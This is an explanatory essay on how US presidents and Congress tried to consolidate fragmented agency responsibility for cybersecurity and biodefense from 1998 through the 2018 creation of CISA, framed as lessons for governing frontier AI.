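# Lessons for AI from Fragmented US Responsibility for Cybersecurity and Biodefense

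## What fragmented responsibility means and how governments try to fix it

Responsibility for a national problem in the United States is often split among several federal agencies. Cybersecurity, the defense of computer systems against intrusion and sabotage, is a long-standing example. So is biodefense, which covers preparation for dangerous disease outbreaks, whether they arise naturally, from a laboratory leak or from an attack. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is a newer example. Several departments and White House offices each handle part of the work, and none is in charge of all of it. Since 1998, presidents and Congress have tried a series of arrangements to give cybersecurity and biodefense central leadership. Those attempts offer some evidence about what the same arrangements could do for AI.

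### How Congress divides the work

Congress gives every federal department its duties and its money, usually in separate laws. One kind of law creates an agency or program and sets out what it must and may do. Annual appropriations acts provide money that an agency may spend only for stated purposes. Department heads answer to the president and to the congressional committees that oversee their departments and set their budgets, not to one another. The Secretary of Homeland Security can ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to protect hospitals differently, bargain with it or take the matter to the White House, but cannot order the change unless a law grants that power.

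A few laws give one agency something close to control over another's decisions. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the wildlife agencies before major actions. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) points out that the wildlife agencies' advice is almost a veto in practice, because an agency that ignores it risks penalties and defeat in court.

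The president oversees all the departments but has limited power to reorganize them. Richard Nixon created the Environmental Protection Agency in 1970 by reorganizing the executive branch, but Congress still had to define the new agency's powers. Congress has at times given presidents temporary authority to reorganize, but since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, using it has required a vote in Congress. Large mergers therefore need legislation.

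Freeman and Rossi collect the main theories of why Congress divides a task among several agencies. Each congressional committee oversees its own agencies and tries to win them a share of any new work. Dividing the task also lets members claim credit when things go well and blame another committee's agency when they do not. Lawmakers may want the knowledge of several expert bodies, or may hope that an industry will find two regulators harder to capture than one. Sometimes dividing the task is the only deal that the House, the Senate and the president will all accept. Suppose each wants a different balance between strict car-emission rules and protection for established carmakers. An environmental agency acting alone would set rules too strict for one of them, and a transport agency would set rules too lax for another. If the two agencies share the job, they will probably settle on rules in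 between that all three prefer to no law at all.

Some fragmentation is accidental. Successive Congresses add new duties to old ones until they have created an arrangement that nobody would have approved as a whole. Fragmentation tends to last whether or not it was deliberate, because committees, agencies and the groups they serve all defend their share. But its origin affects how likely it is to be fixed, because members of Congress who divided a task to keep part of it will resist a merger, while those who inherited a confusing arrangement may welcome help in sorting it out.

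Responsibility is also normally divided among agencies. The average law delegates power to almost three executive agencies, according to *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, a study of how agencies make policy together.

### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor that works for Congress, has reported every year since 2011 on federal work that several agencies share. *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015), its guide for analysts and policymakers, gives GAO's standard definitions. Fragmentation exists when more than one federal agency, or more than one organization inside an agency, works in the same broad area of national need and there is room to improve the service. Overlap exists when agencies or programs have similar goals, use similar methods or aim at similar beneficiaries. Duplication, the narrowest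 term, exists when two or more agencies do the same thing or provide the same service to the same people. GAO puts the three on a continuum because fragmentation and overlap can be early signs of duplication.

None of these terms implies that harm has resulted. GAO accepts that a complex or very large task may need several agencies. The problem was harder in cybersecurity and biodefense because several agencies worked on the same need and none was responsible for the whole. Presidents and Congress set out to fix fragmentation in this stricter sense.

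When a ransomware gang breaks into a hospital's network, encrypts its records and demands payment for the key, several federal agencies share responsibility for the response. HHS leads the federal effort on cybersecurity in the health sector, and GAO notes that this role includes coordinating with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the national coordinator for the security of critical infrastructure. The Federal Bureau of Investigation pursues the criminals. The Treasury Department enforces sanctions, so paying the ransom may be illegal if the gang is on its sanctions list. Within HHS, one office helps hospitals through emergencies, another enforces medical privacy rules, and the Food and Drug Administration oversees the security of medical devices.

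Each of these agencies has a real job to do, and the hospital has to deal with all of them while its doctors work on paper. In GAO's terms, the involvement of so many agencies is fragmentation. If HHS and CISA both send the hospital advice on ransomware, that is overlap, and if both scanned the same network for the same flaws, that would be duplication. An HHS preparedness official said at a March 2026 conference that her team had encountered more than 2,200 cyber incidents in 2025 that could affect hospitals and other health organizations, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *HHS Launches New Cyber Assessment Tool to Secure Health Systems* (2026).

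### Six remedies

A consolidation remedy, in the broad sense, is any change meant to put one person, office or agency in charge of a divided task, or to make those who share the task work together. Six kinds appear repeatedly in the history of US cybersecurity and biodefense.

- A national strategy is a White House document that sets common goals and assigns tasks to agencies. By itself it creates no legal powers and moves no money.
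- A lead agency is the one that a law or presidential directive names as first responsible for a shared task. The other agencies keep their own duties and budgets.
- A White House coordinator, often called a czar, is an official whom the president names to align the agencies, usually without powers in law. The coordinator's influence depends on how much the president cares.
- A merged operating agency brings staff, money and services from several places under one head. CISA, which Congress created in 2018, is the main civilian example in cybersecurity.
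- A statutory White House office does a coordinator's work under an act of Congress, so a president cannot lawfully abolish it alone. The Office of the National Cyber Director is one.
- Central review of budgets lets one office read every agency's spending request for the shared task before the president's budget goes to Congress, and press for changes where the money does not match the plan.

Governments also have more modest tools. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, drew on Freeman and Rossi's work to recommend joint rules, written agreements between agencies and better use of consultation. Agencies adopt most such measures voluntarily. These measures are better suited to resolving a conflict between two regulators' rules than to managing a national emergency, when somebody has to set priorities for a dozen agencies.

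### Five tests, and why success is hard to show

Five tests help show whether a new office changes more than the organization chart. The first is whether the person at the center can order an agency to act or can only persuade it. The second is influence over budgets, because funding shapes what agencies do, and a coordinator who sees spending plans only after Congress has them has little leverage. The third is whether the office has its own staff and money or depends on detailees, federal employees whom other agencies lend, continue to pay, and can recall. The fourth is evidence that the shared task itself went better, for instance that hospitals recovered from attacks sooner. The fifth is whether the office survives a change of president, since preparation for rare disasters is worth little if it lapses every four or eight years.

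Laws, budgets and staff lists answer most of these questions, but it is much harder to establish whether a reform improved results. Nobody can observe how the United States would have fared without CISA. Comparing results before and after a reform does not solve this, because attackers change their methods and outbreaks occur irregularly. An agency that makes it easier for hospitals to report attacks will record more of them, so its figures will look worse even though its work has improved.

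Timing also makes these reforms hard to evaluate, because big reforms tend to follow disasters. Congress merged more than forty agencies' homeland security work into one department after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in Freeman and Rossi's judgment only the sense of national emergency made that politically possible. Great disasters are rare, so a quiet period is likely to follow one whether or not the reform did anything. Such reforms also come with new money and public attention, either of which might explain an improvement credited to the new structure.

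Often nobody measured the outcome. GAO complains of a lack of comprehensive and reliable data on the number, cost and performance of federal programs. Even the number depends on where the boundaries between programs are drawn. In 2012 GAO counted 209 federal programs for science and mathematics education in 13 agencies. A year later, a White House committee that drew the boundaries differently counted 252 in 11 agencies. GAO can count the responses to its own advice well. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists 2,148 suggestions to Congress and agencies since 2011. They had fully carried out 1,538 of these, with financial benefits of about $774 billion, based on what GAO calls rough estimates. But financial savings are a poor measure of success in preventing attacks or epidemics. In security, the evidence on results will usually be thinner than the evidence on powers and budgets.

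### The case for leaving responsibility divided

All six remedies assume that division is a fault. The political scientist Martin Landau disputed this in 1969, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He began with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are redundant, with more than one way to do the things that matter. He thought administrative reformers wanted the opposite, with no two agencies doing the same job and no backups. A 2022 post on the defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk, *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*, connects his argument to the mathematician John von Neumann's work on machines with unreliable components. Adding spare parts usually costs less than making every part perfect.

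If an inspector misses one fault in ten, and a second inspector is no better but makes independent mistakes, both will miss the same fault only one time in a hundred. Landau also argued, in a passage that appears in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that in an organization with the absolute minimum of parts, "error could not be detected". If a single agency is responsible for a threat and misjudges it, no other agency is there to notice the mistake.

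Freeman and Rossi defend divided responsibility on different grounds. They prefer the term "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy", which suggests literal copies, because agencies that seem to do the same job often bring different skills or legal powers to it. For example, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce antitrust law, but the Justice Department can bring criminal cases and the commission is independent of the president. Sometimes the separation is deliberate, and a merger would defeat its purpose. One agency writes and enforces workplace safety rules, for instance, and a separate commission hears the employers who contest them.

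Expertise is the benefit of divided responsibility that bears most directly on cyber and biodefense. HHS understands what happens to patients when a hospital loses its records, CISA understands networks, and the FBI knows the gangs. A merged agency would still need all three kinds of specialist and would have to get them to work together, so Freeman and Rossi doubt that mergers remove the problem. They expect disputes between agencies to become disputes within one. GAO found a coordination gap of this kind inside a single department. In February 2026, it reported that HHS had no formal mechanism to coordinate its two emergency preparedness programs, one for state and local health departments and one for hospitals, though such mechanisms had existed before 2020.

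The reply to Landau is that redundancy helps only if someone notices the gaps. His pilot knew that the rudder had failed and had the authority to steer another way. Government agencies may not know which part has failed, and each may assume that another is handling it. If two inspectors each relax because the other is there, and each misses four faults in ten, together they will miss sixteen in a hundred, more than one careful inspector would miss alone. If both work from the same faulty checklist, the second adds nothing.

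Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) addresses this weakness by modeling agencies that choose how hard to work and may want a different policy from the politician who gave them the task. Earlier work had treated agencies' behavior as fixed. Freeman and Rossi conclude from Ting's model that redundancy can be efficient, mainly where an agency's wishes differ from those of its political superiors. They also cite the less hopeful Jason Marisam, who argues that when Congress gives two agencies the same duty, the most common result is that one abandons it.

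Financial regulation bears out this worry, and consumer fraud does so more plainly. Before 2010, five federal agencies regulated American finance, and critics called the system both duplicative and inadequate, since some firms answered to several regulators while certain lenders outside banking answered to none. Congress then created a council of regulators to watch for risks to the whole system, but left most of the existing agencies in place. According to GAO, 13 agencies work against scams and their efforts overlap, yet there is no national strategy, and the agencies do not work together to collect data on how common scams are. This overlap should be ideal by Landau's reasoning, but without someone to look across the agencies, they cannot produce a single estimate of how many people scams affect.

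Freeman and Rossi do not really dispute this. They want the president to lead a stronger coordination effort, and they object more to mergers than to central oversight. But Shah (2018), in *Congress's Agency Coordination*, warns that when Congress writes coordination into law, it may become less clear who in the executive branch is accountable, and the president's control over the agencies may weaken. Biber (2012), responding to Freeman and Rossi, argues that governments will always have to choose between lumping decisions together and splitting them up, and must do so case by case.

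Naming a lead agency does not guarantee oversight either. HHS is responsible for looking across the health sector, but GAO found that it had not adequately monitored whether hospitals and other health organizations were adopting practices that reduce ransomware risk, and that it had not yet carried out all of GAO's recommendations.

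## 1998 to 2010: White House advisers and the Department of Homeland Security

The first remedy for fragmented responsibility over computer networks was a set of lead agencies and a White House coordinator to bring them together. Bill Clinton ordered it on May 22, 1998, in the White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), or PDD-63. He wanted the country to be able, within five years, to protect its critical infrastructure from deliberate attack. Critical infrastructure means the physical and computer systems that the economy and government cannot run without, such as power grids, banks, telephone networks and water supplies.

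### Lead agencies and a coordinator who could not direct them

Clinton assigned one department or agency to work with the companies in each sector. Commerce took information and communications, Treasury took banking, the Environmental Protection Agency took water, and the Energy Department took electric power, oil and gas. A senior official from each had to work with an industry representative on a plan that listed the sector's weak points and how to fix them. For work that only government does, the Justice Department and FBI led on law enforcement, the CIA on foreign intelligence, the State Department on foreign affairs, and the Defense Department on national defense. Every department remained responsible for its own computers.

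This put each industry in touch with officials who already knew it. But an attack that spread from telephone companies to banks and then to power plants would fall under three departments. Clinton assigned a National Coordinator for Security, Infrastructure Protection and Counter-Terrorism to integrate the plans. The first was Richard Clarke, who had worked on counterterrorism in the White House since the early 1990s.

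Clarke's post gave him access to senior people, but it was designed to be weak in authority, budget influence and staff. He was a full member of meetings of cabinet officers or their deputies on infrastructure, and he chaired a group of senior officials from the departments. But under the White House directive the coordinator "will not direct Departments and Agencies". Clarke could advise on spending during the ordinary budget round. The departments lent him, at their own expense, the staff who combined the sector plans, and that staff was due to disband at the end of September 2001 unless the president extended its term. Clinton wanted companies to take part voluntarily and meant to regulate only if the market failed badly.

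Clinton also set up something closer to an operating agency. He authorized the FBI to expand its National Infrastructure Protection Center, where investigators worked with staff on loan from the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the lead agencies. The center had to warn of attacks, investigate them and coordinate the response, and other departments had to share information with it as far as the law allowed. Warning and investigating can conflict, because investigators often want to keep evidence quiet while companies want early warning. Perhaps for that reason, Clinton also encouraged industry to create its own clearinghouse, which would have no law enforcement role.

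### Clarke's post under George W. Bush

The arrangement continued after Clinton left office, largely because George W. Bush kept Clarke. In October 2001, the White House announced that Clarke would be the president's principal adviser on cybersecurity and would chair a government-wide board, the President's Critical Infrastructure Protection Board, which Bush created by executive order that month. Section 4 of the order left the departments' existing authorities and roles unchanged, so Clarke was again a chairman without the power to give orders.

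His main work was the National Strategy to Secure Cyberspace, which the White House released in February 2003. It set priorities such as a national system for responding to cyberattacks, and it made the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) the main point of contact for industry. Like PDD-63, it relied mostly on companies to act voluntarily. Clarke, its chief author, left before anyone could carry it out. He told the operators of internet early-warning centers that Bush had endorsed the document and announced his resignation in the same e-mail, according to Government Executive's *White House cybersecurity chief resigns* (2003).

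John Tritak, who ran the Commerce Department's infrastructure protection office, had left three weeks earlier, according to Nextgov's *Security guru Clarke confirms departure* (2003). *Clarke Leaving Security Post* (Fisher, 2003) described the result as a power vacuum at a crucial point in the new department's development. The White House then abolished the board and moved its responsibilities to DHS. Howard Schmidt, a former Microsoft security chief who had served with Clarke on the board, stayed at the White House briefly and then resigned too, according to Internet News' *White House To Lose Top Cybersecurity Advisor*. Bush had kept Clarke's post when he took office, but his reorganization eliminated it. He needed no vote in Congress, because an executive order had created the board and he could rewrite that order entirely with another, the White House's *Executive Order 13286* (2003).

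Clarke told a House subcommittee on April 8, 2003, that no top-level official now worked full time on the safety of the country's networks, eWeek reported. He wanted a chief information security officer with authority over all agencies, and he thought the attempts of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, to fill that role had been inadequate. Mark (2003), in *Former Bush Officials Rap IT Security*, adds that Clarke credited the government with great strides but thought DHS lacked the staff and resources to carry out the strategy. Clarke had a personal stake, since he was judging the arrangements that had replaced his own. But his own post had also lacked the authority he was asking for, under both presidents he served during his almost five years in it.

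### What the merger moved and what it left outside

DHS was a much larger remedy. Congress created it in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, and most of its parts came together in March 2003. Five of them worked on networks and infrastructure:

- the FBI's National Infrastructure Protection Center, apart from its investigators
- Tritak's old office from the Commerce Department
- the Federal Computer Incident Response Center, which helped civilian agencies deal with intrusions, from the General Services Administration
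- the National Communications System, which kept government telephone links working in emergencies, from the Defense Department
- a center for modeling how failures spread through infrastructure, from the Energy Department

Much of the government's cyber expertise and authority stayed outside DHS. The National Security Agency (NSA) remained in the Defense Department. Clinton had told it to test government systems, set security standards and circulate warnings about threats. The FBI kept its computer crime investigators. Clinton had put them in one center with the people who warned companies, but the two groups now worked for different departments. Treasury, Energy and the other sector agencies still dealt with banks and utilities, a division Bush confirmed in a December 2003 directive. OMB still oversaw the security of agencies' own computers, and DHS could not order another department to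 fix a dangerous flaw in its network.

Even so, the merger did better on the five tests than Clarke's post had. DHS had its own employees, budget and statute, so it carried on when Barack Obama took office in 2009. Its secretary could give orders to the units inside the department. Outside it, DHS mostly had a duty to coordinate, much as Clarke had, but without his place in the White House. It is harder to say whether networks became safer. Officials who left the department and companies that dealt with it complained about rank, money and attention, but nobody produced a reliable measure of security before and after the merger.

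The first complaint was about rank. Schmidt had tried to become the top cybersecurity adviser to Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security. The job went to Robert Liscouski, who had worked in information security at Coca-Cola and became assistant secretary for infrastructure protection, according to Internet News' *ITAA Calls for Cybersecurity Czar*. Liscouski was responsible for physical sites as well as networks. The Information Technology Association of America, an industry group, protested that the government was giving up a "bully pulpit" and asked Bush and Ridge to appoint a senior official to lead on cybersecurity.

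In June 2003 DHS set up a National Cyber Security Division under Liscouski. Amit Yoran, who had co-founded a computer security company, became its director that September and resigned about a year later at very short notice. Industry contacts told reporters that the department's lack of attention to computer security had frustrated him. Members of Congress had already been pressing DHS to make the job more senior. Michael Chertoff, Ridge's successor, announced in July 2005 that an assistant secretary would take charge of cybersecurity and telecommunications, but the post stayed empty for more than a year.

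Rod Beckstrom left in March 2009, after about a year as head of a separate DHS center that was supposed to link the government's cyber units. He objected that the NSA dominated the department's cyber work and that his center had received only a few weeks of funding in a year. His case is the clearest evidence that the merger's boundaries caused trouble. DHS had the civilian mission, the NSA had far more people and skill, and an official with a tiny budget had to negotiate between them. Yoran's departure is weaker evidence, because a security entrepreneur can find better-paid work outside government, and some turnover would have happened under any structure.

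### The anthrax letters and the division of biodefense

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. One victim was an assistant to Tom Brokaw, the NBC News anchor. Robin Cleveland, a member of a later commission on weapons of mass destruction, retold Brokaw's story at a December 2008 hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *World at Risk*, 2010). Black lesions spread across the assistant's body, and for three weeks Brokaw kept getting wrong diagnoses despite his money and contacts. He finally sent a biopsy to the Army's institute for infectious diseases at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and the institute concluded that a spider had bitten her. The government took seven years to identify its suspect, Bruce Ivins, who worked at the same institute and died before prosecutors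 could charge him.

Cleveland blamed part of the delay on weak microbial forensics, the science of tracing a germ to its source, and the lack of a library of samples to compare against. Reorganizing agencies would not have closed either gap. The merger also did less for biodefense than for cybersecurity. DHS took over the national stockpile of emergency medicines and the disaster medical teams from HHS, the health department, but Congress returned the stockpile in 2004 and the teams at the start of 2007. Both depended on medical expertise that had mostly stayed in HHS, so the transfers had split one job between two departments.

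Bush tried to settle who did what in biodefense with a directive, HSPD-10, on April 28, 2004. The public version is the White House's *Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004). The table shows how the White House divided the main tasks.

| Task | Who was responsible |
|---|---|
| Coordinating the federal response to an attack inside the United States | DHS |
| Responding to attacks abroad | State Department, with Defense support on request |
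| Assessing threats and protecting infrastructure | DHS |
| Building a system to detect attacks early | DHS |
| Keeping weapons away from states and terrorists | State, Defense, Justice and the intelligence agencies, with no single lead |
| Anticipating new or engineered germs | HHS |
| Medical care for mass casualties | HHS |
| Vaccines and drugs | HHS, including research that it shared with DHS and Defense |
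| Decontamination | Environmental Protection Agency, with six departments |

This division would be hard to apply in an outbreak because, as the directive warned, an attack might resemble natural disease and so be recognized late. In the early days, doctors and health officials would be managing what they took for an ordinary epidemic, with HHS in charge. Once someone suspected an attack, DHS would take over coordination of the whole federal response. HHS would keep the medical part, which is most of the work in an epidemic, and neither secretary could overrule the other.

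HSPD-10 passed few of the tests. Bush gave no department new legal authority over another, and the public text contained no budget. The specific instructions to agencies were in a classified version, so outsiders could not check whether anyone had followed them. The achievements the White House listed were mostly inputs, including a thirtyfold increase in HHS funding for bioterrorism research, enough smallpox vaccine for every American, and BioWatch, a network of air sensors in major cities. These purchases may have been worth making, but they do not show how quickly the government would recognize an attack or how many people it could treat.

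### Project BioShield and the 2006 law

Drug companies have little reason to develop treatments for diseases that almost nobody catches. To give them an incentive, Congress enacted Project BioShield in July 2004, setting aside $5.6 billion over ten years so that the government could promise to buy a vaccine or drug before a company had finished developing it. Responsibility was divided between DHS, which certified the threats that were serious enough to qualify and held the fund in its budget, and HHS, which chose the products and signed the contracts.

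BioShield's first big contract, for a new anthrax vaccine, failed. HHS agreed in late 2004 to pay VaxGen, a small company, almost $900 million, then canceled two years later after VaxGen missed a deadline for starting a clinical trial. The choice of an inexperienced company probably contributed more to the failure than the split between departments did. BioShield was the strongest remedy for funding problems in this period, because Congress set aside the money for ten years and so it did not depend on annual bargaining. The protection was incomplete, however, and there were later attempts to spend the fund on other programs.

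Congress went further in December 2006 with the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act, which made HHS the lead for the federal public health and medical response to emergencies and created an assistant secretary for preparedness and response. The act also set up the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority to pay for the expensive stage between a promising laboratory result and a usable product. The assistant secretary's office had a legal mandate, staff and money, and it continued under Obama, but it had no authority outside HHS. Even within HHS, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) still ran the stockpile and the main grants to state health departments, so the assistant secretary did not control all of the department's preparedness work.

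Bush meanwhile added another strategy in October 2007, for public health and medical preparedness. According to its text in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (2007), it drew on three earlier strategies, including HSPD-10.

### The Graham-Talent commission

In 2007 Congress created a commission on preventing the spread and terrorist use of weapons of mass destruction. Former senators Bob Graham, a Democrat, and Jim Talent, a Republican, were its chairman and vice chairman. The nine members and their staff interviewed more than 250 people in about six months, and the members agreed unanimously on the report, *World at Risk*, published in December 2008. They warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, and that it would more likely be biological than nuclear.

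The forecast got most of the attention but was the weakest part of the commission's report. When senators asked how the commission had arrived at the date, Graham told the Senate committee that it was a judgment, and Talent acknowledged that no intelligence pointed to 2013. No mass-casualty attack with a biological or nuclear weapon occurred by that date. A single forecast of "more likely than not" can be reasonable and still miss, but it gives little support to the commission's other conclusions, which need to be judged on their own evidence.

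Its findings about laboratories were better supported. Cleveland told the senators that at least seven bodies helped oversee biological research, including the Agriculture Department, DHS, the Defense Department, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration. She was surprised to learn that the CDC and FDA, both part of HHS, were disputing which of them should regulate the procedures for investigating an outbreak or a bioterrorist attack. Laboratories had no common definition of the top two levels of biological containment. Cleveland also thought no agency was really in charge of germs that infect both animals and people.

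Almost everyone at the hearing wanted a single regulator, but they disagreed about which one. Senator Susan Collins pointed out that the CDC and the Agriculture Department focused on health and safety and lacked a security perspective. The commission chose HHS anyway for laboratories that handle human germs, presumably because a regulator has to understand the research. Collins also doubted that a voluntary code of conduct would work. She said that when Congress regulated chemical plants, good companies had adopted excellent practices on their own while others had not, which was unfair to the careful ones. Cleveland replied that a code was worth trying first because the government needed scientists' cooperation, and she expected binding rules to follow.

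Congress then extended the commission for a year, and in January 2010 Graham and Talent published a report card, the WMD Commission's *Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism* (2010). They gave 17 grades, including an F for the government's ability to respond to a biological attack quickly enough to prevent mass casualties, which they called the most significant failure on the card. They found no national plan for coordinating federal, state and local work after an attack, even though the White House had published five relevant strategies since 2002. They judged almost every step of the response to be weak, from detecting a disease to distributing drugs and treating the sick.

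Graham explained on PBS why he cared more about response than the commission's title might suggest. A terrorist with a biological weapon will look for the place where it would do the most damage, so a country that can treat its people quickly is a less attractive target. If an attack happens anyway, a good response could keep casualties in the thousands, when they might otherwise reach tens or hundreds of thousands.

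The F should be read with some caution, because Graham and Talent were grading progress on their own recommendations and they alone decided the final marks. The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 was a better test, because it was a real emergency with months of warning. The epidemic peaked before most Americans could get the vaccine, and the government could not tell how many people had caught the disease. Better coordination could plausibly have fixed the counting problem, since the information sat in many separate surveillance systems. The vaccine delay had more to do with production, because manufacturers grew the virus in eggs and it grew slowly.

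The office that Congress created in 2006 to develop countermeasures was secure in law but also underfunded. Graham and Talent cited an estimate that developing vaccines and drugs against the threats DHS had identified would cost $3.4 billion a year for five years, and Congress had provided less than a tenth of that for 2010. Graham and Talent added that both the administration and Congress had tried several times to "raid" the BioShield fund for programs unrelated to national security. Federal spending on biodefense since 2001 had nonetheless passed $60 billion.

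The commission had also wanted one White House national security aide to take charge of proliferation and work on nothing else (Washington Times, 2008). Congress had suggested an office in 2007, but the commissioners preferred a single adviser whom the president could appoint without Senate confirmation. Tim Roemer, another member, told the senators that the adviser might sit at the National Security Council, under the vice president or somewhere else. Obama did appoint a coordinator for weapons of mass destruction, and Safety+Health's *Bipartisan commission to U.S.: Improve terrorism response, prevention capabilities* lists the step among the card's four A or A-minus grades. But in the text beside the grade, the WMD Commission concluded that no official yet had both enough authority over the agencies and direct access to the president. Twelve years after Clinton appointed Clarke, the same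 objection applied to a new coordinator's powers, and a later biodefense commission would take up the question again.

The report card also gave Congress an F. Graham and Talent counted between 82 and 108 committees and subcommittees with some oversight of DHS, six years after the commission on the September 11 attacks had urged Congress to consolidate them. Roemer, who had also served on that commission, reminded the senators that Congress had enacted 39 of its 41 recommendations but had left out the reform of Congress. Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the hearing, replied that his committee had tried and failed to persuade its colleagues. He promised to try again, but thirteen months later the report card recorded virtually no progress.

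## 2009 to 2024: civilian cyber defence gathered into one agency

Barack Obama kept the division he inherited in 2009. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was in charge of civilian networks, while much of the government's technical skill was at the National Security Agency (NSA). In 2010 the Pentagon opened Cyber Command to run military operations in computer networks. It placed the command next to the NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland, and put one general in charge of both. That autumn the secretaries of defense and homeland security agreed to post staff to each other's cyber centers, so that DHS could draw on the NSA's knowledge while keeping the lead on civilian networks.

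There were good reasons not to hand those networks to the NSA. It intercepts foreign communications in secret, and many members of Congress did not want it watching the systems Americans use to file taxes and claim benefits. Companies also grew warier of the agency after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed in 2013 how much data it collected. But DHS then had to build its own expertise, which took years. Around 2011, the department's inspector general credited it with progress but found that it still had no plan for carrying out Richard Clarke's 2003 strategy and no performance measures, according to Defense Daily.

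DHS also lacked legal power. Senators Joseph Lieberman and Susan Collins sponsored a bill to give it a role in setting security standards for companies that run critical infrastructure. Business groups objected even after the sponsors made the standards voluntary, and in August 2012 the bill fell eight votes short of the 60 it needed in the Senate. The next round of legislation dealt mainly with the government's own computers.

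### The 2014 laws and the breach at the personnel office

Congress passed several cyber laws in December 2014. The most important, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, settled who could tell civilian agencies to secure their systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) kept responsibility for overall policy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security became responsible for carrying it out, with the power to issue Binding Operational Directives, which agencies must follow. OMB had assigned DHS much of this work since 2010, but only by a memorandum that a later budget director could have withdrawn. Congress also kept civilian cyber defence separate from the NSA. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies retained control of their own systems, and DHS got no power over "national security systems", which handle classified and military information.

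Another of the laws gave the National Cybersecurity and Communications Integration Center a basis in statute. DHS had opened the round-the-clock center in 2009 to collect reports of intrusions, circulate warnings and help victims. Companies could refuse its help.

In mid-2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, announced that intruders had stolen records on about 21.5 million people. Most had applied for background checks, and their files held details of debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts that a foreign intelligence service could use to identify or blackmail officials. American officials blamed China. OPM's inspector general had warned in November 2014 that some of its systems lacked valid security authorization and had suggested shutting them down, but OPM kept them running.

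At OPM, the official who saw the danger could only advise the managers with the authority to act, and they did not act. A binding order from outside might have made them do so, but the breach is not evidence either way, because the intruders copied the clearance files in the summer of 2014, months before Congress created the power to issue such orders. DHS issued its first directive in May 2015, a few weeks after OPM discovered the intrusion, and gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems. That December, Congress also let the secretary issue emergency directives against immediate threats, and required civilian agencies to use the department's intrusion sensors.

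### Dividing up the response to an attack

Victims of a serious intrusion still had to deal with several agencies. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, said that companies and citizens too often asked, "who do I call for help?", according to MeriTalk's *New White House Directive Amps Up Federal Cyber Response*. Obama responded on July 26, 2016, with PPD-41, the White House's *Presidential Policy Directive* (2016) on cyber incidents. Hunton's *White House Releases New Policy on Federal Cyber Incident Response* (2016) places the directive after the OPM breach and the hacking of more than 700,000 Internal Revenue Service accounts.

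Obama divided the government's work on cyber incidents into three concurrent parts and named a lead agency for each part when an incident was "significant", meaning likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

| Part of the response | Main tasks | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| Threat response | Investigate at the victim's site, gather evidence, identify the attacker, disrupt further attacks | Justice Department, through the FBI and a joint task force |
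| Asset response | Give the victim technical help, limit the damage, find others with the same weakness | DHS, through its integration center |
| Intelligence support | Analyze trends, share intelligence, find gaps in knowledge | Office of the Director of National Intelligence, through its cyber threat center |

A message reprinted in Government Technology's *Presidential Policy Directive PPD 41 United States Cyber Incident Coordination* compared a cyberattack to arson, with DHS as the firefighters and the FBI as the police. A hacked company looks after its own business, including its dealings with customers, lawyers and reporters, while the agency for its sector keeps the rest of the government informed of the attack's effects.

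For a significant incident, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The National Security Council's senior committees can call for one, as can any two agencies that regularly take part in the White House's cyber response group. One must also form when an incident hits infrastructure on a DHS list of sites where an attack could be catastrophic. The group has no commander, and under PPD-41 each department keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the department heads agree otherwise. Nobody's legal authority changes. Like Clinton in 1998, Obama named leads who could coordinate but could not give orders to other departments. Still, it was an improvement that the FBI and DHS now had written roles and that officials knew in advance when they had to meet.

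The largest test came in December 2020. Russian intelligence officers had slipped malicious code into updates of SolarWinds network management software and used it to enter at least nine federal agencies and about a hundred companies. The White House formed a coordination group of the FBI, the intelligence director's office and DHS's new cyber agency, with support from the NSA. The group quickly organised the response. But the intruders had been inside for months, undetected by the government, when the security company FireEye found them. PPD-41 covered only the period after discovery, so it could not have helped the government detect them sooner.

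### What the 2018 law changed

DHS ran its cyber work from a headquarters unit called the National Protection and Programs Directorate, whose name gave outsiders little idea of what it did. On November 16, 2018, Donald Trump signed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Act of 2018, which turned the directorate into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The law renamed the directorate, made it an operating agency within the department, and gave it a director who reports to the Secretary of Homeland Security. The agency had divisions for cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications. Christopher Krebs, who already ran the directorate, could stay on as director. Some of the directorate's work did not fit the new agency, so Congress moved the office that manages biometric identity records to another part of DHS. It also required the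 secretary to decide where the Federal Protective Service, which guards government buildings, belonged.

In Section 5, Congress ruled out any new regulatory or enforcement powers for the secretary and protected the existing powers of every other agency. Section 6 authorized no extra money. CISA was to give infrastructure companies analysis and technical help "upon request" and consult the agencies responsible for each sector, whose roles stayed the same. A congressional report that appears in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* described the purpose as carrying out "existing authorities" more effectively, and Krebs said at the signing that CISA "continues NPPD's mission", according to HSToday (2018).

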